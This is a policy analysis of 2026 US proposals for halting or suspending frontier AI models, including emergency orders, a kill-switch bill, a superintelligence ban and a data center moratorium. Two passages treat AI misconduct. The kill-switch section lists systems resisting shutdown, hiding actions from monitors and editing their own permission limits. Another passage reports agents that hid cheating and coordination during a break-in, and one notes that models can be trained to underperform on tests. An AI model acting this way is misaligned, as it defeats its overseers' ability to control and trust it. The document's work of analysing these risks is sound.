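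A developer could not challenge a provisional order in court until the Secretary had issued a final one, except on constitutional grounds. A provisional order that lapsed before then might never face ordinary court review. The federal district court in Washington could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. Judges applying that test check whether an official's reasoning was sound and legal, and don't decide for themselves how dangerous the model is. Either side could appeal within 30 days to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

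A developer could also ask the Secretary to lift an order, and the Secretary would have 14 days to answer. The Secretary would have to lift it once the developer met the order's conditions or the danger had passed. Violations could cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

### Anthropic's draft and the judge's order

Anthropic confirmed on October 16, 2026, that it was circulating a draft bill among lawmakers, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The public knows the bill's contents mainly from a Politico report, which CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* summarizes.

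The government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls. If that list is complete, the draft leaves out chemical weapons such as nerve gas, which the FRONTIER Act includes.

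Under Anthropic's draft, independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess each lab and its frontier models. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have to report it to the department within 72 hours of completing the assessment. The FRONTIER Act also allows 72 hours, but counts them from when the auditing organization determines that the risk exists, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. If an evaluator discovered a danger in the first week of a six-week assessment, the reported wording of Anthropic's draft might let it wait more than five weeks before telling the government.

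The department could then ask a federal district judge in Washington to suspend the model. The press accounts don't give the standard of proof or say how long a suspension could last. An appeal would normally go to the D.C. Circuit. The judge's role is the main difference from the FRONTIER Act, which would let the Secretary stop a model first and defend the decision later.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

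After a serious incident, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to stop a model from running, shut it down, or suspend access for particular users. Covered companies would have to maintain the technical ability to take these steps. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill in the House on July 23, 2026.

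The bill covers systems whose computing power for development would cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. The company must also earn at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If that phrase means the particular model, a new model would be exempt until the year after its release, because it had no revenue the year before. The more sensible reading is that it means the company's covered models in general. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, would update both definitions every year. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that the agency would also decide which incidents count, but the text lists those itself:

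- someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- the system does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- the system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- the developer or operator loses control, which includes cases where the system changes its safety restrictions without permission

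The Secretary could issue an order only after determining that one of these "has occurred". A warning would not be enough, though *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) describes the power more broadly, as applying to a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". For use when there is credible evidence of a coming incident, the bill would have CISA consider requiring companies to have graduated controls, such as slowing a model down.

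A small incident can be enough for the Secretary to act, because only one kind of incident requires deaths or financial damage. For example, if a coding assistant edited the file that limits its own permissions, it would have changed its safety restrictions without authorization. The Secretary could then order the company to act, even if the user noticed the edit within a minute. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident, so a court might reject a nationwide shutdown over such an edit. The bill sets no standard of proof for the Secretary's determination.

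All four kinds exclude events during "red-teaming or other structured testing". That exclusion might cover the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI was testing the models responsible. The government could argue that the models were no longer being tested once they left the isolated environment, since the bill's definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that the phrase covers the break-in.

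A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, and the Secretary would have five days to answer. If the Secretary didn't answer, the request would count as refused. The order would stay in force while the Secretary reconsidered it. The company could also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order. An order would have no expiry date, and the bill doesn't require the Secretary to lift it when the danger passes. The penalty for disobeying an order could reach $20 million a day, twice the FRONTIER Act's maximum.

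### The Senate negotiators' draft

In September 2026, three senators were negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of advanced models it judged unsafe. The senators were John Thune, the majority leader, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators might introduce a bipartisan AI safety bill the following week. No text was public four days later. On October 7, Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reported that Thune was still working on his bill.

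The draft would create a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Developers would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the senators were also considering whether to let the Secretary of Commerce demand proof that a developer was taking such steps.

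A duty of care could let the government act earlier than the FRONTIER Act does. A developer that releases a model without testing whether it could help someone make biological weapons has arguably failed to take reasonable steps, even if nobody is planning an attack. The Secretary wouldn't have to show that a disaster was impending. But this would work only if the senators connected the duty to the blocking power, and Stan reports that they were still discussing how much power the government would have. A company could challenge a decision in federal court. Nothing public indicates what the government would have to prove or how long a block would last.

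Which dangers it covers is also unclear. Cruz wrote on X that the three were working on catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats, a focus that might leave out cyberattacks. Klobuchar wanted any agreement to require developers to work with government experts on testing.

### The Cantwell and Warner frameworks

Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, was not part of Thune's negotiations. She released her own six-point framework on October 7. Under it, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would set safety standards for frontier models, including open-source ones. Government testers and outside groups would then test the models continuously. Systems that have dangerous capabilities, or that can improve themselves in ways that bypass safety controls, would get closer review.

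Under the framework, independent auditors would verify that a developer met the federal safeguards before it released a covered model, MeriTalk reports. The framework doesn't specify whether a failed audit would prevent the release. If so, the audit requirement would amount to a power to block models, with the auditor making the first decision. A committee aide told Roll Call that the enforcement mechanism would be worked out in later discussions and could include civil or criminal penalties.

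Senator Mark Warner's SAFE AI Act proposal also relies on testing led by the standards agency. Crowell & Moring also describes a ban on software meant to bypass AI safety controls, but mentions no power to stop a model. The ban would target people who make and spread such software. It might help when a model is dangerous only after someone gets around its safeguards, but many jailbreaks are cleverly worded requests, and it is hard to see how a software ban would cover those.

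### Do officials already have this power?

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get an export license before giving any foreign person access to Fable 5, its most advanced public model, or the more capable Mythos 5. The requirement applied anywhere in the world and included Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality at short notice, so it turned both models off for everyone.

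Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites reports that another American company had warned officials about a way around the models' safeguards. The workaround reportedly gave access to unrestricted cyber capabilities, including finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic disputed this in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), saying that the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It had received only verbal evidence from the government. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but the government published neither its evidence nor the letter, so outsiders couldn't check either account.

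On June 26 the department let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5 the next day.

The letter relied on two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a license when an item might reach a military intelligence service in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown, a law firm, finds several steps in this reasoning new:

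- The department had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology.
- It treated using a model over the internet as an export. In published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had taken the view that remote access to software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code.
- It applied a rule about particular countries to every foreign person in the world.

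The Remote Access Security Act, a bill pending in Congress, would give the department authority over remote access, which suggests its sponsors don't think the department has it now. The second ground has more factual support, since Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities could interest foreign military intelligence. That might justify requiring a license for users in China, but it's much harder to justify requiring one for a Canadian law office.

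Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the order. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) notes that the company dropped the case after the government lifted the controls, so whether the order was legal is still unresolved. Officials have still shown that they can get a model taken offline within hours, because few companies would risk violating an export control order while waiting for a court to rule.

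The FRONTIER Act would restrict this power only partly. Federal officials, including the president, could limit a model for posing an imminent catastrophic risk only through the Act's emergency orders, and any other order issued on that ground would be unenforceable. But the clause doesn't cover other reasons, so a future Secretary could still use export controls by citing foreign espionage. The Secretary would therefore be freer to act against a smaller danger than against a catastrophic one. Anthropic's draft, as reported, would prohibit any other agency or official from suspending a model. If the final wording has no exception for export controls, it would rule out a repeat of what happened to the company in June.

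### A $400 million cyberattack

Suppose an auditor finds that a model already on the market could enable a cyberattack next month. The auditor estimates the damage at $400 million and expects no deaths or serious injuries. The developer is large enough that every proposal covers it.

| Text | Could the government stop the model? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Probably not | The estimate is below $1 billion |
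| Anthropic's draft | Probably not | Same damage threshold, and a judge would also have to agree |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Not before the attack | Homeland Security could act once the damage reached $100 million |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Unclear | The senators have not published a definition of an unsafe model |
| Cantwell framework | Unclear | It leaves enforcement for later |
| Warner's SAFE AI Act proposal | Apparently not | It describes testing and a ban on bypass tools |
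| Existing export law, as used in June 2026 | Possibly | It has no damage threshold, but no court has ruled on this use |

The answer under the FRONTIER Act depends on what the estimate means. The bill requires a material risk of more than $1 billion in damage, and an average can hide such a risk. Suppose the auditor thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the attack costs $200 million and a 20 percent chance that it costs $1.2 billion. The average is

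0.8 × $200 million + 0.2 × $1.2 billion = $400 million.

A one-in-five chance of exceeding the threshold is arguably material, so the Secretary might have grounds for an order. If the auditor is confident that the damage will be between $300 million and $500 million, the Secretary has no grounds. Part of the cost might not count toward the threshold, because the bill covers damage to property and a court could decide that sales lost during an outage aren't property.

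Under the Kill Switch Act, the government would generally have to wait until an attack had caused serious damage before it could intervene. If an attack would cause $400 million in damage in total, at $20 million a day, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to wait five days, until the damage reached $100 million, and could then try to prevent the remaining $300 million. The developer might also argue that a criminal's use of its model isn't the model's own "conduct". The Secretary could act sooner, regardless of the damage, if the model had hidden its actions from a monitoring system.

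The reported Senate power has a different gap, because it covers blocking a model's release and this model is already out. Unless the final text also covered withdrawing released models, the audit would have come too late.

### Political misuse or a late response?

The June suspension is the best evidence for the danger of political misuse, though it doesn't prove it. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) reports speculation that the government was singling the company out. But on June 26 another AI company announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing its newest models first to a small group of trusted partners, so officials' concern about cyber capabilities wasn't limited to Anthropic. Anthropic, however, received an order rather than a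 request, and without published reasons outsiders can't tell whether the difference was justified.

The FRONTIER Act would do less to prevent a repeat of the June suspension than its long list of procedures suggests. A provisional order could last 45 days, more than twice as long as that suspension, so the same thing could have happened under the bill without a judge considering whether the danger was real. The Secretary would have to explain the basis for the order to the developer and Congress, which is an improvement. But the public might not learn the reasons, because the bill requires publication only of final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order.

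A wrongful order could also be very expensive. A company earning $50 million a day from a model would lose $2.25 billion in 45 days, and some of its customers might never come back. Section 8 provides no compensation. The bill stops the Secretary from issuing successive provisional orders on the same facts, but a single order might still seriously harm a company that depends on one model.

The simplest protection is to require a judge's approval first. Federal judges can issue temporary restraining orders within a day, sometimes before hearing from the other side. That is fast enough for an attack expected next month, but it might be too slow for a model that is already copying itself to other computers, when a few hours could matter. At that point, the government may also have only a credible warning, not yet the evidence a judge would want.

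A better rule would let the Secretary suspend a model immediately for perhaps seven days and require a judge's approval to extend the suspension. The government could then respond to a real emergency, but a Secretary who wanted to punish a company would soon have to show evidence to someone outside the administration. Congress would need to bar repeated seven-day orders on the same facts, as the FRONTIER Act does for its provisional orders.

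Faster procedures don't help if the danger is below the threshold. Lowering the threshold to $100 million would cover the hypothetical cyberattack, but it would also let officials shut models down in many more cases. For smaller dangers, such as a $400 million risk, the government could instead order the developer to fix a safeguard or restrict one capability, and reserve full suspension for catastrophic cases. Trahan's planned revision of the FRONTIER Act, which would let officials order corrections, might do part of this.

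An order also works only if the company can carry it out. In June, Anthropic could turn its models off for everyone but not for foreign users alone, so a restriction on some customers became a worldwide shutdown. The Kill Switch Act's requirement to maintain finer controls would be useful under any of these proposals. But Lieu has acknowledged that his bill as written wouldn't affect open-weight models, according to an article on his office's website. A FRONTIER Act order could stop the developer from distributing more copies, but it wouldn't bind people who already had a copy and weren't working with the developer.

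## What would the Sanders–Casar bill ban, and what would it pause?

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban anyone from building or deploying artificial superintelligence. It would also pause work on less capable but still advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had written safety rules. Companies could then resume that work only with the department's permission. The pause would apply to a whole class of models, without the finding about a particular model that an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act requires.

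Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Greg Casar, a Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the bill on September 3, 2026. The announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), called it "forthcoming legislation", and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that the full text was not yet out. However, MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* gave September 3 as the date of introduction. The sponsors released the text on September 23 and said they were introducing the bill that day. The bill had no number as of that afternoon, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The sponsors' release, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*,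 names no other cosponsors.

### What counts as superintelligence?

The definition of superintelligence changed during those three weeks. The first version is in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, and the second is in the September 23 release. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the bill text. In each version, a system counts as superintelligence if it meets either the ability test or the danger test.

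| Version | Ability test | Danger test | Covers a system that someone could easily modify to pass the ability test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early September summary | Matches or exceeds people across "a broad range of domains or tasks" | Could plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government | Yes |
| September 23 release | Exceeds people across "most domains" | Could destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government | Not mentioned |
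| Bill text, as Stan describes it | Exceeds people in most domains or tasks | Could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity | Not mentioned |

The later versions are narrower. To pass the ability test, a system must do better than people, not just equal them, in more than half of all domains or tasks. Under the earlier wording, ten fields out of a hundred might have counted as a broad range. The release also drops the word "undermining", which could have covered a program that spreads false stories about the government.

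The Hawley–Blumenthal bill is narrower in one respect, because it covers only systems that might also be able to modify themselves to get around human control. Under the Sanders–Casar ability test, a sufficiently capable system would be illegal even if it always obeyed its operators.

In an interview excerpted in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar described superintelligence differently, as AI so powerful that it goes beyond people's ability "to control it or turn it off". This is closer to what worries the sponsors, but it would make a poor legal definition on its own, because software doesn't have to be intelligent to be hard to turn off. A simple computer worm can spread to so many machines that nobody can remove every copy.

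### Testing the definition on three systems

Whether the ban already covers today's best models depends on which people the department compares them with. Suppose testers give a model 100 cognitive tasks, and it beats the average adult on 80, the typical professional on 55 and the best specialist on 15. The model would count as superintelligent, and so be banned, under the first two comparisons but not the third. As this invented example shows, the choice of comparison group can matter more than the change from "a broad range" to "most". None of the three versions in the table specifies the group.

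The strongest recent results don't settle whether the ability test would ban today's models. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said he believed he had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers, while working with the company's Claude chatbot. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that nobody has verified the claim. Even if the proof is correct, mathematics is only one field, and a person was involved. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, responded that superintelligence "is arriving", but he described AI that outperforms the best humans in nearly every field as still to come. Today's models are therefore probably legal under the ability test if they are compared with specialists, though a prosecutor might have a case if they are compared with the average adult.

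A narrow system, such as a program that plays chess or predicts the shapes of proteins better than any person, would normally be legal because it exceeds people in only one domain. But the words "or tasks" could make some narrow systems illegal. If 60 of the 100 tasks on the department's list involved writing software, a system that could only write software might beat people at most tasks. The department would have to weight the tasks to avoid this.

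The danger test also would not cover most narrow systems. A tool that designs viruses might help a terrorist kill many people, but it could not plan and carry out the attack itself.

Developers can often improve a finished model cheaply by fine-tuning it or connecting it to other software. The early summary covers a model that "can easily be modified" to pass the ability test. If the bill text has no such wording, a company could legally build a model that falls just short of the test, and a customer who made the last improvement would break the law instead. Thousands of customers could be in that position if the model were open-weight.

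Keeping the wording would close this gap but create other problems. A $100,000 modification would cost 0.01 percent as much as a $1 billion training run, so the developer could easily afford it, but most individuals could not. Developers also can't foresee every improvement, so a legal model could become illegal overnight because a researcher published a better way to fine-tune it. Congress could address this by giving developers a fixed time to restrict a model after someone shows that the modification works.

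### The list of precursor abilities

Casar told reporters that the bill also bans AI systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". This category may affect current models more than the definition of superintelligence does. According to Roll Call, the characteristics include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Crowell & Moring lists abilities that seem similar, such as accelerating AI research and resisting shutdown.

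The accounts differ on what happens to a system that has one of these abilities. Casar says in the release that the bill would "immediately halt" dangerous capabilities, including AI's ability to develop new AI in place of people. According to the same release, the department would supervise their removal. Stan reports that the section-by-section summary treats self-modification as a warning sign. A company could have to withdraw a model that people already use if the ability were banned, but would face closer monitoring if it were a warning sign.

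If this is a ban, the item about deceiving humans is much too broad, because almost any chatbot can write a convincing lie when a user asks for one. Axios reports that in the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents also tried to hide their cheating and coordination. That is a much more serious kind of deception, and Congress could target it by covering only systems that deceive their developers or operators to get around controls, as the FRONTIER Act's incident-reporting rules do.

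Removing an ability is also difficult. Developers can train a model to refuse requests about weapons, but the knowledge often remains, and fine-tuning can make the model use it again. A more thorough approach is to train a new model without the dangerous data. Training a large model this way would be advanced AI development, so a company might need an exemption from the pause to comply with a removal order.

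### What would the pause stop?

The pause would begin immediately after enactment. According to Stan, the section-by-section summary defines an advanced AI system as one trained with 10^25 operations or more, a tenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. The pause could therefore affect some companies that neither of those bills would cover. The ten thousand chips from the earlier example would reach 10^25 operations in about eleven and a half days.

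Casar said the bill would not pause all AI, and he was enthusiastic about AI's potential for "medical breakthroughs". A hospital could keep developing a small model that reads scans. But a medical model trained with more than 10^25 operations would apparently have to wait, even if it had no dangerous abilities, because the threshold doesn't depend on what the model is for.

The sponsors' one-page summary and their release describe the pause as applying to development. Neither requires companies to withdraw existing advanced models, so customers could probably keep using them, unless a model counted as superintelligence or had a banned precursor ability. Neither document expressly exempts research. Academics could presumably still study a finished model by giving it questions or examining its weights, but training a new model above the threshold would be development, even if done only to study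 safety.

The pause is hardest to apply to updates. Suppose a company learns that a trick makes its chatbot explain how to produce a nerve agent, a problem it could fix with a day of extra training. The update would use almost no compute, but the model's total training compute is far above 10^25 operations. If the pause is read broadly, it would forbid the fix and leave the public less safe. A rule could allow updates that reduce a danger without making the model generally more capable, though developers and officials would sometimes disagree about which updates qualify.

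The pause would not cover data center construction. A separate Sanders bill, printed on March 25, would halt that construction (U.S. Congress, 2026).

### What would end it?

The pause has no fixed end date. Stan reports that it would end when the new department is fully staffed and has set clear rules. According to the sponsors' release, the department must also have a process for reviewing models.

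The Department of Artificial Intelligence would have to hire scarce specialists and write rules on a subject without settled tests. The Department of Homeland Security came together quickly: Congress established it in November 2002, and most of its component agencies moved into it the following March. But those agencies already had staff, buildings and legal powers. If the AI department took one year to open and another 18 months to issue its rules, the pause would last two and a half years.

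These conditions also give politicians odd incentives. A president who opposed the pause could end it sooner by staffing the department quickly and issuing weak rules. Senators who wanted the pause to continue could refuse to confirm the department's leaders or to fund it. Almost every federal agency has vacancies, so a company could argue that the department was staffed well enough while the government disagreed. A better version would list the required rules, name the official who decides when they are complete, and let a court review that decision.

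### Charters and approval of models

The bill would replace the pause with a licensing system. Any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department, according to Stan. Roll Call describes two further steps for its systems:

1. Before development, the company would submit a plan to the department.
2. Before public deployment, it would need the department's final approval.

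These requirements would go further than S. 5616, under which a developer could release a model unless officials prohibited it. The charter resembles the one in Jayapal's framework, but the department would grant charters to large companies too, so Congress would not have to vote on charters for OpenAI or Google. Reviewing plans before development would also address a weakness of the Romney group's license, which applied only at release. Officials could object to a risky experiment before the model existed, when stopping it would cost the company much less.

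The department would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle, with scientific advice from a new board of AI experts. It would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, which would presumably mean deleting every copy of the weights. This is straightforward on servers the developer controls, but not once someone has published or stolen the weights.

### Prison and forced dissolution

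A person who violates or tries to get around the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company that does so would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". According to MeriTalk, this legal action permanently dissolves a company and cancels its charter.

Such penalties could deter a company that would treat a fine as an ordinary expense. At the Hawley–Blumenthal bill's minimum fine of $1 million a day, a year of violations would cost a company $365 million. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, a company could not pay to avoid dissolution, and its executives and engineers could go to prison.

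But the one-page summary lists no penalty for a company short of dissolution. Suppose an engineer misjudges the size of a training run and the company stops it at 1.1 × 10^25 operations. Dissolving the company would be absurd, and a prosecutor would probably refuse to try. If hospitals and banks ran on the company's software, even a serious violation might go unpunished because dissolution would harm so many customers. Fines and orders to delete a model are penalties the government could realistically use.

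The prison terms make the vague definition a constitutional problem as well. A criminal law must give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids, and in *Johnson v. United States* (2015) the Supreme Court struck down part of a federal sentencing law for failing to do so. An engineer can calculate whether a training run will exceed 10^25 operations, but can't know whether the finished model will exceed "human cognitive performance" in most domains if nobody has specified the domains or the humans to compare it with. The pause would therefore probably be easier to enforce than the ban.

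Congress could fix much of this by having the department publish a list of tests, a comparison group and a passing score. Prosecutors would then have to prove that a person knowingly crossed the published threshold. But a developer could train a model to do badly on a fixed list of tests, so the department would need to keep some questions secret while making the legal standard public.

### Other proposals on recursive self-improvement

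Casar also said on the September 23 press call that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He and Sanders worry that a system designing its own successors could become superintelligent before anyone outside the company noticed.

Two other Democratic proposals target this process: a Human Control Over AI Act planned by Representative Ro Khanna of California, and a framework from Abdul El-Sayed, a Michigan Democrat.

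A rule about recursive self-improvement would be easier to check than a ban on superintelligence. An inspector could find out who chose the experiments, who approved them and whether a person could stop the process, without having to decide if the resulting model was smarter than people. But AI companies already use AI to write and test code, so banning every use of AI in AI research would stop ordinary engineering. If the law only required human approval, an employee could approve every step without understanding it. Lawmakers would have to specify how much the person must understand and which decisions AI may not make.

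### Why ban it before it exists?

Sanders argues that companies have admitted they are losing control of their technology, so it would be irresponsible to let them make it more powerful. He has warned of an AI catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic. His office pointed out that major AI companies had said they would halt or pause if their systems became difficult to operate safely or advanced faster than their safeguards, and accused them of doing nothing meaningful to keep their word. Casar objected to letting each company decide how much risk is acceptable, which he said "is not how this works in any other industry".

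Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quoted two current AI company employees who endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence might turn out very well or very badly, and that people "shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who spoke only for himself, said the most likely result of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity".

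These statements deserve some weight because the two men work close to the technology and support a bill that could hurt their employers. The statements don't show how common the view is among their colleagues. Cerón Uribe's argument is easier to defend than Scholz's because it doesn't require catastrophe to be the likely outcome. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 percent. A 1 percent chance of killing eight billion people equals 80 million expected deaths, so a person who thinks Hinton is far too pessimistic could still support a ban.

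In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urges governments to act now instead of waiting for another "warning shot". A ban has to come early to work, because officials might not be able to destroy a superintelligent system that resisted them. The drawback is that legislators must define superintelligent AI before anyone has seen it.

These are good arguments for banning a system nobody can control, but weaker ones for pausing every model above 10^25 operations, because most of those models pose no such danger. The best case for the broader pause is that developers can't reliably predict which training run will produce a dangerous ability, so a safe margin has to include many harmless models. How wide that margin should be depends on how much would be lost by waiting.

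### Would it hand the lead to China?

An American law would not stop AI development in China. If American companies were one year ahead when a two-and-a-half-year pause began, and Chinese companies continued at the same speed, the Chinese companies would catch up after a year and be 18 months ahead when the pause ended. China could then have better cyberweapons and a stronger economy, and Americans would have less influence over how other countries use AI. Trump has described AI as a race the United States must win. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement.

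The calculation probably overstates how quickly the lead would disappear. Chinese developers learn from American research and from using American models, so they might slow down if there were less to copy. But they would still have their own researchers and computers, and some American researchers might move abroad to continue their work.

The bill would make a worldwide ban part of American foreign policy. The new department would work with the State Department on international agreements, and the government would coordinate with allies and use export controls to keep others from building superintelligence. Restricting sales of advanced chips could slow a rival's training runs. But export controls could also make an agreement harder to reach, since China would be negotiating with a country that was trying to hold it back. The United States could offer to relax some controls in return for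 inspections.

Sanders compares this with the nuclear treaty that Ronald Reagan negotiated with Mikhail Gorbachev. The comparison supports talking to a rival, but not necessarily stopping first. Under the 1987 treaty, both countries gave up the same class of missiles and accepted inspections. When Gorbachev paused nuclear testing unilaterally in 1985, the United States kept testing. A better precedent for Sanders is President Kennedy's 1963 announcement that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries also refrained. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such tests less than two months later. But Kennedy's offer was conditional, while the Sanders–Casar pause would begin whether or not China responded.

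*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by a team at MIRI, proposes an international agreement to halt dangerous advances while preserving access to current, safe AI applications. This would answer the China objection much better than a domestic law, if countries could catch cheating. Large training runs need specialized chips and a lot of electricity, which helps inspectors find them, but a small team looking for a more efficient training method would be much harder to detect.

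People who disagree about a unilateral ban often disagree about whether anyone could control a superintelligence. If its owner could control it, the first country to build one would gain enormous power, and an American ban might give that power to China. If nobody could, the country that built it would be destroyed along with everyone else, so the US would give up no advantage by banning it. A US-only ban could still reduce the risk by removing some of the developers who might cause the disaster. Cutting the chance of extinction from 10 percent to 8 percent, for example, would prevent 160 million expected deaths. But a ban could also increase the total risk if less careful developers took the lead.

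The China objection is stronger against the pause than against the ban. Even a fully controllable model far below superintelligence could be valuable for defense, science and business. Under the pause, American companies would have to stop developing such models while Chinese companies continued. Congress could reduce this disadvantage by keeping the ban on superintelligence and raising the compute threshold for the pause. It could also make a longer pause conditional on China accepting the same limits, as Kennedy did with nuclear tests.

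## How would a data center moratorium limit AI?

The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act would stop the industry's computing power from growing by barring companies from building or upgrading the data centers that train and run AI models. Existing data centers could keep running, and the bill would not limit which models companies train or run on them. Sanders's later bill with Casar would instead pause the development of advanced models.

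Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, announced the moratorium together on March 25, 2026, and Sanders introduced S. 4214 in the Senate that day. Ocasio-Cortez filed the House companion, H.R. 9442, on June 24 with nine cosponsors, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The two bills have the same requirements.

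### Which data centers would it cover?

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) treats everything on one site, or on connected sites under common ownership, as a single data center. It counts as an AI data center if it meets either of two tests:

- its owner or tenants use it to develop or operate AI models "at scale"
- it can draw more than 20 megawatts, and it either delivers at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or cools its hardware with liquid

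The moratorium could therefore cover data centers smaller than 20 megawatts. A five-megawatt site that runs a popular chatbot would probably meet the first test, though the bill doesn't define "at scale". A hospital network might need legal advice on whether it could add servers for its diagnostic models.

The second test has the opposite problem, because a site can meet it without doing any AI work. A large cryptocurrency mine with liquid cooling would qualify. Some of the Energy Department's supercomputers would too, since the bill has no exemption for government sites. An air-cooled center that stores photographs on ordinary racks would be exempt, even at 30 megawatts.

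From the day of enactment, construction and upgrading "may not commence or proceed", so a company with a half-finished building would have to stop work. The ban on upgrades matters as much as the ban on construction, because a company could otherwise gain computing power by replacing its old chips with faster ones. But the bill doesn't define an upgrade. Swapping a failed chip for an identical one is presumably a repair. If the manufacturer no longer sells that model, though, the only replacement may be a better chip, and the owner would have to guess whether installing it was legal.

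The bill sets no fine for breaking the moratorium. The Secretary of Energy could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits conditional on compliance. But the government would probably have to ask a court for an injunction to stop a company that kept building.

The Secretary would also publish quarterly reports on every AI data center, covering its finances, water, energy, emissions, noise, cooling chemicals and wages. The list doesn't include the number of chips or the amount of computing they do, a strange omission from a bill meant to slow AI. In each report, the Secretary must also certify that every center has used no government subsidies. Many existing centers have received tax breaks, and the bill doesn't specify what happens if the Secretary can't truthfully certify a center.

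Congress probably has the power to impose a moratorium. In a report that Legis1 summarizes, the Congressional Research Service found that the power to regulate interstate commerce could support direct rules on building data centers, although no court has decided the question. Congress could not order state officials to enforce the halt. Owners of half-built sites might demand compensation. In 2002 the Supreme Court ruled that a 32-month building moratorium around Lake Tahoe did not automatically require compensation, but courts could be more likely to require it for a halt with no end date.

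### What could a 20-megawatt center train?

The H100, an Nvidia chip that many companies have used for training, gives a rough idea. Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 kilowatts per chip once the other parts of the server are included. With efficient cooling, the total comes to about 1.4 kilowatts. A 20-megawatt site could then run

20,000 kW ÷ 1.4 kW ≈ 14,300 chips.

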